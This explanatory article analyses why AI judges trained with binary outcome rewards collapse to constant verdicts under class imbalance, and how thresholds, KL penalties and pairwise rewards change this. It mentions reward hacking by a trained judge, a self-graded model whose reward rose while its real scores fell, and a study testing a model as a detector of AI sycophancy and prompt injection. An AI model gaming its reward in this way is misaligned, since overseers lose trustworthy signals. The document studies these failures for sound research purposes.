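# Why binary outcome rewards can collapse to constant outputs under class imbalance, and what pairwise and ranking rewards change

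## What are binary outcome rewards, and what does collapse to a constant output mean?

A binary outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final result. The model earns 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. AI developers use such rewards to train language models to solve problems, and also to train *judges*, models that assess answers. Suppose a language model samples 1,000 answers to a set of maths problems and 900 of them are correct. If a judge earns a point for each right verdict, one that always returns "correct" gets 90% of the points but misses all 100 errors, which it is meant to find. In constant-output collapse, a judge gives nearly every input the same verdict or score.

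In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a maths solution, writes a critique and ends with True or False. A script gives a reward of 1 if that verdict matches the known label and 0 if it doesn't. In one run, about 75% of the training solutions were incorrect, and the model quickly shifted towards answering False to everything. The problem went away when they used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They call the behaviour reward hacking, which usually implies that the model is exploiting a mistake in the reward. But this collapse didn't require a mistake, because even if the script scored every verdict correctly, always answering False would still get about three quarters of the maximum reward.

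### Outcome rewards and kinds of judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the attempts that work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the reward by comparing the final answer in a response with a reference answer, or by running generated code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models in which a response earned a fixed reward if its answer was verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLVR as the newest type of post-training, alongside instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests) and preference tuning (which fits its responses to human tastes). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, report that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning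 models.

A program can check an answer only when someone has supplied a reference answer or tests. Judges cover many of the other cases, and they also pick the best of several candidate answers once a model is in use. A judge can itself be trained with an outcome reward, receiving 1 when its verdict matches the answer's true label.

The simplest judge is a classifier, which reads a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Developers usually train it by supervised learning with binary cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A scoring head is a small output layer that produces a number. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual construction, which replaces a language model's next-token prediction layer with a linear layer that produces one score. The score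 need not be a probability, since it may serve only to rank answers. Classifiers and scoring heads overlap a good deal. The head in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) is both, because it uses a sigmoid function to convert its score to a value between 0 and 1 and is trained with cross-entropy.

A language model can also write out its verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to say whether a solution is correct with a single Yes or No, and used the probability of Yes as the score. A variant writes out its reasoning before answering. Other developers prompt an off-the-shelf model to grade without further training, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues trained their judges to imitate worked examples, and Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which is possible because a script can reward a written verdict.

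Trained judges need answers with labels on them, and a cheap supply is a language model's own attempts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give an early example from OpenAI. They fine-tuned a generator on about 7,500 grade-school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution by whether it reached the known final answer. That comes to some 750,000 labelled solutions with nobody grading by hand. (The marks are imperfect: a solution that blunders its way to the right number counts as correct.)

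Labels from this procedure are *self-sampled labels*, and their mix depends on how good the generator is. If a generator solves 90% of its problems, 90% of its answers are labeled correct, while a weak generator's answers are mostly labeled incorrect. Zhang and colleagues always trained on a balanced mix, which they had to construct. In *$V_1$* (2026), the judge trains alongside the solver on the solver's latest answers, so the share of correct answers available for training rises as the solver improves.

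### What a policy gradient does

A *policy* is the model regarded as a source of random outputs, and a policy gradient is the rule for improving it. The model samples an output, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make that output more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, write this step as the reward multiplied by the gradient of the output's log-probability. With a 0/1 reward, only outputs that earn 1 produce an update, though outputs that earn 0 still tend to become less likely because probabilities must add up to one. Many systems first subtract an average reward, so that the update directly lowers the probability of below-average outputs. They add other machinery as well, but *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that these methods still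 share binary correctness as their signal.

Suppose a fresh judge applies the equivalent of a fair coin toss to each of the 1,000 answers. It outputs "correct" about 500 times and gets a point for about 450 of those verdicts. It outputs "incorrect" about 500 times and gets about 50 points. Under the rule, the pushes towards "correct" therefore outnumber the pushes towards "incorrect" by nine to one. Each push is tied to a particular answer, so together they carry some information about what a correct answer looks like. But all 450 also push the model to output "correct" more often whatever the answer, and it can learn to do that without learning any maths.

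### Measuring a constant judge

Accuracy alone does not reveal the damage. Call an answer *positive* if its true label is correct and *negative* if its true label is incorrect. The *base rate*, written π, is the share of positives, here 0.9, and *class imbalance* means a base rate far from one half in either direction. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of positives that the judge accepts. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of negatives that it rejects. Accuracy is an average of these rates, with weights that come from the base rate:

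accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

*Balanced accuracy* uses equal weights instead, so it is (TPR + TNR)/2. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as one half.

The table compares the constant judges with a hypothetical judge that reads the answers. This judge accepts 810 of the 900 positives and rejects 70 of the 100 negatives.

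| Measure | Always "correct" | Always "incorrect" | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| True negative rate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

On accuracy the useful judge loses to the useless one by two points. A constant score ties on every comparison of a positive with a negative, hence the AUROC of one half. (The last two rows agree because these judges give only yes/no verdicts, for which AUROC and balanced accuracy always coincide. A judge with finer scores can return the same verdict every time and still rank answers well, if all its scores fall on one side of the cut-off.)

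*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in two real judges, compared on 1,000 labelled examples, of which 8.3% contained a violation. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other examples. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%, which gave it higher accuracy than judge A (0.90 to 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 to 0.81). A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of about 0.92, higher than either.

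Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on Youden's J, which equals TPR + TNR − 1 and ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. J is 0 for either constant judge and 0.6 for the imperfect one in the table. If two models differ by 10 percentage points in how often they are right, a judge with a J of 0.6 will show a gap of 6 points on average, and a constant judge will show none. According to Gupta and Joshi, J also scales the learning signal when a judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. A fully collapsed judge therefore provides no learning signal.

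### Other failures with the same name

*Diversity collapse* affects generators. After RLVR, a model often does better with one attempt at a problem but worse with many, sometimes worse than before training, because its attempts have become too alike. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this to the shape of the reward. Any model that puts all its probability on outputs the checker accepts has an expected reward of exactly 1, however it divides that probability among them. The reward alone therefore does not favor a model that produces many different correct answers over one that repeats a single correct answer.

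A common remedy is to penalize the model for straying from the original model, as measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). As the penalty's weight approaches zero, the theoretical optimum approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged. But a real model may be unable to represent that optimum. Dymetman's toy experiment uses strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the checker accepts the 9 of 27 strings whose first and last tokens match. The model being trained chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. With a penalty weight of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single token. With a weight of 0.1, it put 97% on one string.

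Other models with the same restriction come much closer to the filtered ideal, so the restriction is only part of the explanation. Dymetman found that a model without the restriction can also collapse when the penalty is weak, because of the path gradient training takes. The tie among fully valid models is an exact mathematical result, but Dymetman calls the claim that weak penalties drive practical models towards a few outputs a qualitative prediction.

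None of this describes the judge of the 1,000 answers. A generator that repeats itself can earn the full reward with answers that are all correct and that still change from problem to problem. The constant judge earns only 0.9, and a perfect judge would beat it. In fact Dymetman's tie cannot arise for a judge that outputs a one-word verdict, since each answer then has exactly one right verdict and the result assumes at least two acceptable outputs. (A judge that writes a critique first does have many acceptable outputs. Its critiques could lose variety while its verdicts stayed accurate.)

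*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the term *advantage collapse* for a stall in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several outputs per prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. When all the outputs earn the same reward, the gradient vanishes.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" that also ends in a constant verdict, but for a different reason. One model both wrote responses and graded them against a checklist, and its own grades supplied the reward. Saying yes therefore earned reward at any base rate, because the grades were not checked against true labels. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while the measured reward rose. With true labels, as in the 1,000-answer example, a constant "correct" does well only because most of the labels are "correct".

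### Pointwise and pairwise feedback

The judge of the 1,000 answers gets *pointwise* feedback, which means that its judgment of each answer is marked against that answer's own label. *Pairwise* feedback rewards the judge for preferring the better of two answers to the same problem. Collot and colleagues note that pairwise labels are inherently balanced: every pair has one winner and one loser, even if 90% of all answers are correct. A judge that gives every answer the same score ties on every pair and gains nothing from the base rate. The usual loss for training on comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss, depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it does not fix their absolute level. One of two wrong answers may still win its comparison, so Liu and colleagues consider pointwise models more suitable where each answer needs a score of its own. Feedback can also be pointwise when the judge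 is shown two answers at once. The judge in *$V_1$* is shown pairs, but it is rewarded for scoring each answer close to that answer's own 0/1 label.

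## Why can a constant answer earn almost the highest reward?

The imperfect judge of the 1,000 answers is less accurate than the constant one because most of its rejections are wrong. It rejects 70 incorrect answers and 90 correct ones, so if it labeled all 160 "correct" instead, it would lose 70 points and gain 90.

### The best verdict under a 0/1 reward

Let x stand for everything the judge can make out about an answer, and p(x) for the probability that an answer with those features is correct. Saying "correct" earns p(x) on average and saying "incorrect" earns 1 − p(x), so the best verdict is "correct" whenever p(x) is above one half. Bayes' rule splits p(x) into the base rate and the evidence:

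p(x) / (1 − p(x)) = π / (1 − π) × L(x)

L(x) is the *likelihood ratio*: how common answers like x are among the positives, divided by how common they are among the negatives. Since p(x) exceeds one half when the left-hand side exceeds 1, the judge should say "correct" when

L(x) > (1 − π) / π

With π = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1/9. It pays to reject an answer only if answers like it are more than nine times as common among the errors as among the correct answers. The imperfect judge rejects 70% of negatives and 10% of positives, which gives its rejections a likelihood ratio of 1/7. That is real evidence of an error, but too weak at this base rate. (It would be strong enough if fewer than 87.5% of the answers were correct.)

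If no answer has a likelihood ratio below 1/9, "correct" is the best verdict on every answer, and no judge using the same evidence can earn more than one that always says "correct". Longer training or a better optimiser would lead to the same result, because this kind of collapse does not come from a fault in training.

The evidence x depends on who is reading the solution. A maths solution's answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect reader would have p(x) equal to 0 or 1 every time and would always beat a constant verdict. A weak judge may find nothing in the same solutions that moves p(x) far enough to change its verdict. The constant verdict can therefore be the best policy for one model and a poor one for another on identical data.

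That makes it hard to tell which kind of collapse Yang and colleagues saw when their judge started answering False to everything. About 75% of the training solutions were incorrect, so answering "correct" had the higher expected reward only when the likelihood ratio was above 3. One way to find out would be to test the judge trained on balanced data on the original data mix. If it were right more than 75% of the time, a better rule than always answering False existed and the first run had failed to find it.

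### A worked example

Suppose the judge boils each answer down to one score. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for correct answers and on 0 for errors. A random correct answer then outscores a random error about 76% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.76. The ratio of the two bell curves at a score s is exp(s − ½), and with π = 0.9 the rule becomes: say "correct" when

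s > ½ − ln 9 ≈ −1.70

The rule rejects an error only if it scores at least 1.7 standard deviations below the average error, and only about 4.5% of errors do. Out of 10,000 answers, the rule rejects 45 of the 1,000 errors and about 31 of the 9,000 correct answers. It judges about 13 more answers correctly than a constant judge that always says "correct", a gain of 0.13 percentage points. The constant judge therefore earns more than 99.8% of the highest reward possible with this score.

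The same score does much better on balanced data:

| Base rate π | Reject when L is below | Errors rejected | Accuracy of the best rule | Gain over the constant judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 69% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 27% | 77.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 1/9 | 4.5% | 90.13% | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 1/99 | 0.002% | 99.00% | under 0.00001 |

Every row uses the same score, with an AUROC of 0.76. A different cut-off would catch more errors but reduce accuracy. If the evidence were better, with the two averages two standard deviations apart instead of one, the best rule at π = 0.9 would reject 46% of errors and reach an accuracy of 93.0%. So whether a constant verdict is nearly unbeatable depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the base rate.

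### A taxonomy of imbalance

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, start from the same Gaussian model and try to say how much imbalance is too much. They use three quantities: the ratio of majority to minority cases (η), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations (Δ), and the number of training examples per input feature (κ). The share of minority cases that the best rule catches is then

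Φ( Δ√κ/2 − ln η/(Δ√κ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ and κ both 1 and η = 9, this gives the 4.5% of the worked example.

They sort problems into four regimes by how fast the error rate changes as ln η grows. A problem is Normal while the rate of change is at most a tenth of its peak, Mild up to half the peak, and Extreme above half. It becomes Catastrophic once η exceeds exp(Δ²κ/2). In the worked example, that limit is about 1.65, or a base rate of only 62%.

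The formula for minority cases is useful, but the labels attached to it are too strong. Beyond the catastrophic limit, the best rule still catches some minority cases, although Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué state that it assigns every input to the majority. Their own formula gives a catch rate of one half at the limit, and their table of regimes lists average rates between 0.24 and 0.34 beyond it. Gaussian scores have no bound on the likelihood ratio, so a few minority cases always cross the decision threshold. The lowest achievable error rate also falls with imbalance, from 31% to 10% between the first and third rows of the table above, because imbalanced data are easier to classify correctly. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué state that it rises, but that is true of the *balanced* error rate. Their use of √κ also implies that extra training data can push the usable separation above the true one,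 which is impossible.

A safer reading is that the limit marks the imbalance at which the best rule misses half of the minority class.

Their experiment is easier to accept. They took a balanced genomic dataset and removed cases from one class until the other outnumbered it 100 to 1. Logistic regression and three related models caught 75–80% of the minority cases at the start and almost none by 20 to 1, while a random forest still caught some at 100 to 1. Part of the decline must come from scarcity, though, because 400 training examples at 100 to 1 include at most about four minority cases.

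### How training reaches the constant verdict

Training doesn't always find the best rule, so it is worth following what the gradient does. The simplest case is a blind judge, which ignores the answer and says "correct" with probability q. Training adjusts the *logit* of q, ln(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value. The expected reward is

πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) = (1 − π) + (2π − 1)q

A small change in the logit changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the gradient on the logit is

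(2π − 1) q(1 − q)

The first factor is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. It is 0.8 when π = 0.9, zero when the data are balanced, and negative when most answers are incorrect, so training pushes the judge towards whichever verdict is in the majority. The second factor is largest at q = ½ and approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1. With π = 0.9, the gradient is 0.2 at q = 0.5, 0.072 at q = 0.9 and 0.008 at q = 0.99. Under plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about seven times as long as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

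This fading also affects judges that can read. For a single answer, the same calculation gives a gradient of (2p(x) − 1) q(x)(1 − q(x)), where q(x) is the judge's probability of saying "correct" to that answer. Take an answer that is almost certainly wrong, with p(x) = 0.05. While the judge is still tossing coins, the gradient on this answer is −0.225. Once the judge says "correct" 99% of the time, it is −0.009, or 25 times weaker. A judge that says "incorrect" once in a hundred tries rarely gets the chance to find out that it pays. So a judge can drift to the constant verdict early on, while it still can't tell the answers apart, and then learn very slowly from evidence that would justify something better. (Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, should soften this.)

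### What a KL penalty changes

Let β be the weight of the KL penalty for straying from the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero for each possible output, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The optimal probability of each output is its probability under the original model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is one.

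A blind judge has two outputs, "correct" and "incorrect", with expected rewards of π and 1 − π. If it originally said "correct" with probability q₀, it ends at

logit q = logit q₀ + (2π − 1)/β

The penalty keeps the judge from collapsing completely, but when its weight β is small, the judge still ends up close to collapse. With π = 0.9, a judge that starts out equally likely to say "correct" or "incorrect" ends up saying "correct" 69% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.4 and 98% if β is 0.2. At β = 0.1, it says "incorrect" about once in 3,000 verdicts.

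Dymetman derives the same form for a generator facing a checker, with 1/β in place of (2π − 1)/β, and uses it to show that the effect of a given β depends on how often the original model passes the check. To have 90% of outputs pass, β must be about 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. For a judge, the effect also depends on the base rate π. With β = 0.2, the coin-tossing judge ends up giving the majority verdict 98% of the time when π = 0.9, but only 73% of the time when π = 0.6. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty altogether. Without it, nothing stops the blind judge from collapsing to a constant verdict.

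The KL penalty also doesn't help a blind judge tell right answers from wrong ones, because it only pulls the judge back towards its original behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, for policies in general, the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. In the formula above, that pressure is 2π − 1, which is present whatever the value of β.

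If the judge reads each answer, the log-odds of a "correct" verdict shift by (2p(x) − 1)/β, where p(x) is that answer's chance of being correct. With β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.5, the probability q of a "correct" verdict rises to 0.982 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and to 0.9999 for one with a 95% chance. Almost every sampled verdict on these two answers is "correct", but the probabilities still rank them by their chance of being correct.

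### Why cross-entropy behaves differently

For a forecast q, the cross-entropy loss is −ln q when the answer is correct and −ln(1 − q) when it isn't. On average, gradient descent moves the blind judge's logit in proportion to π − q, which is zero when q equals the base rate π. The best constant forecast is therefore 0.9, and a higher one increases the average loss. Forecasting 99.9% for every answer gives an average loss of 0.69, about the same as forecasting 50%. The 0/1 reward, by contrast, keeps rising as the judge says "correct" more often. A judge that says "correct" at random 90% of the time earns 0.82 on average, and it can raise that to 0.90 by always saying "correct".

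A forecast of 0.9 for every example accurately reflects the overall rate in the data, though it isn't very informative. It becomes a constant verdict only when someone applies a cut-off of 0.5.

With cross-entropy, any dependence between x and the label also lowers the best achievable loss, even if it is too weak to change a verdict and therefore has no effect on the 0/1 reward. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.9, the best forecasts have an average loss of 0.282, compared with 0.325 for the constant forecast. The loss falls by 13%, while the error rate falls by only 1.3% in relative terms, from 10% to 9.87%. A typical correct answer gets a forecast of about 94%, and a typical incorrect answer gets about 85%. Fewer than one answer in a hundred gets a forecast below one half, so the verdicts are nearly constant, but the forecasts still have an AUROC of 0.76.

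The gradients differ as well. Take again the answer with p(x) = 0.05 and a judge that puts it at 0.99. Cross-entropy pushes on the logit with a strength of 0.94, about a hundred times the 0.009 from the 0/1 reward. Confident mistakes get the strongest correction, where the 0/1 reward gives them almost none. (*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In the blind judge's policy gradient, that division would turn the push into π − q, exactly as in cross-entropy.)

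Li, Roughan and Karunarathne (2026), in *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance*, give an example of near-constant verdicts with informative scores behind them. They simulated staff attendance records with about 42 attendances for every absence. They then trained a model with a standard setting of focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that plays down easy examples. The model identified only 12.4% of absences, although its F1 score, with attendance as the positive class, was 0.989. By the twentieth pass through the data, its average forecast of attendance was 0.62 for people who were in fact absent, while its forecasts for people who came in clustered around 0.9. The scores separated the two groups, but most of both lay above one half. (The setting also happened to weight the majority class three times as heavily as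 the minority, which can't have helped.)

### Majority gradients early in training

Most evidence on how class imbalance affects training comes from supervised classifiers. They should recover more easily than a judge trained on a 0/1 reward, because their losses strongly correct confident mistakes, but they still often go through a phase that looks like collapse.

One reason is that a constant is the easiest thing to learn. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks first learn to output the average label, which is π for 0/1 labels, whatever the input. The paper proves this for linear networks with bias terms (learned constants added inside the network), under a symmetry condition on the data, and reports the same behaviour in convolutional networks. Removing the bias terms stopped it in the linear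 networks but not in the convolutional ones, because the features that ordinary images share act like a constant input. The early constant phase disappeared when the images were rearranged so that different classes had no overlap. The answers used to train a judge surely share a great deal too, but the study did not test language models.

The early phase is harmless on balanced data. On imbalanced data the average label sits on the majority's side of the cut-off, and the minority class suffers. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, work out when a training step makes the minority worse. Each step follows the sum of the two classes' gradients. If the majority's gradient is C times as long as the minority's and the angle between them is α, a small step lowers the minority's loss only when

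1 + C cos α > 0

When the two gradients are the same length, this fails only if they point in exactly opposite directions. When C = 9, it fails once the angle between them exceeds about 96 degrees, so even a mild conflict makes it fail. Early in training, C is roughly proportional to the imbalance.

In Francazi and colleagues' experiment with a class ratio of 60 to 1, the model recognised all of the majority class and none of the minority within the first pass through the data. It began to learn the minority only after the majority's gradient had shrunk. They stress that the ratio of gradients drives this, and that the number of examples is just one influence on that ratio. A class that is harder to learn can have the same effect, and the link with imbalance weakens as training goes on.

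Li and colleagues found that the majority's pull weakens very fast. When the model forecasts one half, every example pulls equally hard, so with equal class weights the majority's pull exceeds the minority's by exactly the ratio of their numbers. With the class weights in their experiment, the formula for this starting point predicted a ratio of about 119. The ratios they measured were far lower from the first pass onwards, partly because the model had moved away from one half within the first few batches.

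Leaving the majority-only solution can take far longer than reaching it. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved in *When majority rules, minority loses* that each solution for the full data has a nearby solution that ignores the minority, provided the minority contributes little to the loss. Gradients between the two solutions are tiny. They trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then added the minority (about 3% of the examples) and continued training. The model needed another 469 passes through the data on average, although its parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall size.

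Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, found a similar delay when they trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two of them ten times as common as the others. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare ones from each other only at step 183. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the labels express it, and the gap between common and rare classes grows with the imbalance. This ordering result does not carry over directly to a judge, which has only two classes and so only one distinction to learn.

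*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, from networks trained with cross-entropy on 30 imbalanced datasets. Accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three passes through the data. On most of the datasets, accuracy on the minority class's training examples fell to zero, then eventually recovered to nearly 100%. Much of that recovery was memorisation, since the networks still did badly on unseen minority cases.

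Severe imbalance did not always cause the early drop. There was no drop in one dataset with a ratio of 110 to 1, where the classes were very well separated and the network learned both at the same rate. There was also none in a dataset with a ratio of 111 to 1, which had less separation but more than 1,290 minority examples, although the network learned the minority class more slowly. The drop did occur in a third dataset, which had a ratio of 36 to 1 but just seven minority examples.

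## How does the choice of threshold cause or hide the collapse?

When one label is much more common than the other, a judge can earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict, and developers can often influence how common each label is. Many training labels start as a graded quantity, such as the share of attempts at a question that succeed. A *labelling threshold* turns that quantity into 0 or 1, and a poor choice can create the imbalance that leads to collapse. After training, a *decision threshold* turns the judge's score into a yes/no verdict. A poor choice here can make an informative judge look collapsed, and tuning this threshold can make a useless judge look good.

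### The labelling threshold

Suppose a judge has to predict whether a language model can solve a question. The developer samples eight of the model's answers to each of ten questions, and the numbers of correct answers per question are 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and labels a question positive if its pass rate reaches that threshold.

| Labelling threshold | Meaning of a positive label | Positives | Accuracy of the best constant verdict | Ordered pairs kept |
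|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | solved at least once | 10 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 0.5 | solved at least 4 times | 8 | 80% | 16 of 40 |
| 0.8 | solved at least 7 times | 5 | 50% | 25 of 40 |
| 0.9 | solved all 8 times | 3 | 70% | 21 of 40 |

Every row uses the same questions and samples. A 0/1 reward pushes a blind judge towards always answering yes when the threshold is 0.5, and towards always answering no when it is 0.9. At a threshold of 0.125 there are no negatives, so always answering yes gives perfect accuracy.

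A threshold of 0.8 balances the labels, but it also changes what the judge learns. The model solved each of the five negative questions at least once, so these labels don't help a developer find questions that the model can't solve.

Every cut also discards information. The ten questions form 45 pairs, and in 40 of them the model did better on one question than on the other. The last column counts how many of those 40 pairs still get different labels. With a cut at 0.5, a question solved five times gets the same label as one solved eight times, while the labels for questions solved three and five times differ as much as those for questions solved once and eight times.

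The labels near the cut are also noisy. With eight samples per question, a cut at 0.9 requires all eight to be correct. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, it gets all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so the question usually gets a negative label, and the 0/1 label doesn't show how close it was to the cut.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) analyzes part of this loss for judges whose graded scores become pass/fail rewards. Scaling every score's distance from the cut by the same positive factor changes no verdict. In the ten-question example, halving each pass rate's distance from 0.5 would change no label at that cut. Cole proves that if the scores are jointly Gaussian, adding a third grade, and so a second cut, makes any such rescaling detectable.

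To check this on realistic scores, Cole took a judge that graded maths and science answers on seven criteria and rescaled one criterion at a time. None of the 14 rescalings could be detected from pass/fail verdicts, but all of them could be with three grades. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time, though it was given both score distributions in advance. Changes that leave a score in the same grade stay hidden however many grades there are. For the ten questions, thresholds at both 0.5 and 0.9 would keep 31 of the 40 ordered pairs.

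### The decision threshold

In the Gaussian example with 90% of answers correct, the threshold that maximizes accuracy is about −1.70, and it catches only 4.5% of errors. Moving the threshold to 0.5, midway between the average scores of errors and correct answers, gives true positive and true negative rates of about 0.69 each and raises Youden's J from 0.04 to 0.38. The AUROC is still 0.76 because the scores haven't changed.

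The new threshold lowers accuracy from 90% to 69%. Out of 10,000 answers, it catches about 691 of the 1,000 errors but also rejects about 2,777 correct answers, or four for every error caught. This is the best possible tradeoff if missing an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the near-constant judge is better.

In *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026) trained four standard tree-based models to predict which borrowers would default, and left the threshold at its usual value of 0.5. One of their datasets, Home Credit, has about 307,000 loan applications and a default rate of about 8%. On this dataset, three of the models predicted that nobody would default. Their accuracy was 91.9%, but their AUROCs were 0.719, 0.713 and 0.638. The fourth model had an AUROC of 0.739 and caught 0.5% of defaults.

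These models' scores rank borrowers much better than chance, but their yes-or-no predictions provide essentially no information beyond the majority class. Tanna and colleagues draw that second conclusion about the models as a whole. They also suggest that this kind of collapse sets in when the minority share drops below roughly 10%, but one of the models caught 0.0% of defaults on their other dataset too, where at least 12% of borrowers defaulted.

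They didn't try other cuts, but the Gaussian model gives rough estimates for them. With an AUROC of 0.719 and an 8% default rate, even the most accurate cut would catch only about 0.5% of defaults, so the standard cut's accuracy was already about as high as possible. A cut midway between the two groups' mean scores would catch about 66% of defaults and wrongly flag about 34% of the borrowers who repay.

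### Telling a bad threshold from a judge with no information

The verdicts alone can't distinguish a badly placed threshold from uninformative scores, so the scores need to be checked on labelled examples that weren't used in training. If the AUROC is clearly above one half while the true positive or true negative rate is near zero, the scores contain information that is lost at the current threshold. If the AUROC is close to one half, moving the threshold will almost certainly not help, though there are exceptions, such as a judge that gives errors both its highest and its lowest scores. The best threshold should then be compared with a constant verdict, using whichever measure matters in practice.

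*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports two results that show why that comparison with a constant matters. The paper tests Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability as its answer to a yes/no question about a text, as a detector of misbehaviour by AI models. It measures Jev's performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real failures with the share of real failures that the detector flags.

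On a benchmark of attempts to trick a model into granting access, Jev had an AUROC of 0.953 but an F1 of only 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5, because it hardly ever flagged anything. Fitting the threshold raised the F1 to 0.928, compared with 0.627 for flagging everything, so the low F1 came from a bad threshold.

On a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a fitted cut raised the F1 from 0.640 to 0.901, which looks like a similar success. But the AUROC was 0.540, and flagging everything also scored 0.901, since 82% of the examples carried the failure label. Tuning had simply found the constant verdict. What did help was giving Jev the true answer to each question, which raised the AUROC to 0.941. (The labels turned out to record whether the model's answer was wrong, and not whether it had deferred to the user.)

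An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests a different fault, in which the scores or the labels are reversed. Jev's AUROC was 0.231 on a benchmark of instructions hidden in a model's input. Guo and colleagues traced this to the labels, which recorded how accurately the model performed the hidden task instead of whether it followed the hidden instruction.

AUROC needs enough examples of both classes to mean much. For a judge with no information and no tied scores, the standard error of the AUROC is

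√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

with m positives and n negatives. With 900 positives and 100 negatives this is 0.03. With 45 and 5 it is 0.14, so a useless judge could reach 0.76, the AUROC of the Gaussian example, without being unusually lucky.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. Guo and colleagues compared Jev with another automatic grader on 491 responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The two had similar AUROCs (0.928 and 0.938), but Jev agreed less well with human raters. Its kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.668, compared with 0.790 for the other grader, and the best possible threshold raised it only to 0.688.

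### How much a better cut can gain

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about a video while it is still playing. They tested whether such a model registers internally that the evidence it needs has appeared. Without changing the model, they trained a probe, in effect a scoring head, to predict this from the model's internal activity. They then applied the probe, with the same threshold, to 3,913 short windows from a different benchmark.

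The probe classified 99.28% of the windows as ready, when only 13.06% were, so its accuracy was 0.138. Its classifications had collapsed almost entirely onto the minority class. Yet its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.748, not far below the 0.832 of a probe trained on the new benchmark.

Part of the problem was that 68.8% of the windows in the original training data were ready. But using Bayes' rule to adjust for the new base rate of 13% would lower a typical score only from 0.94 to about 0.51. That is still far above 13%, so the scores themselves must have shifted as well.

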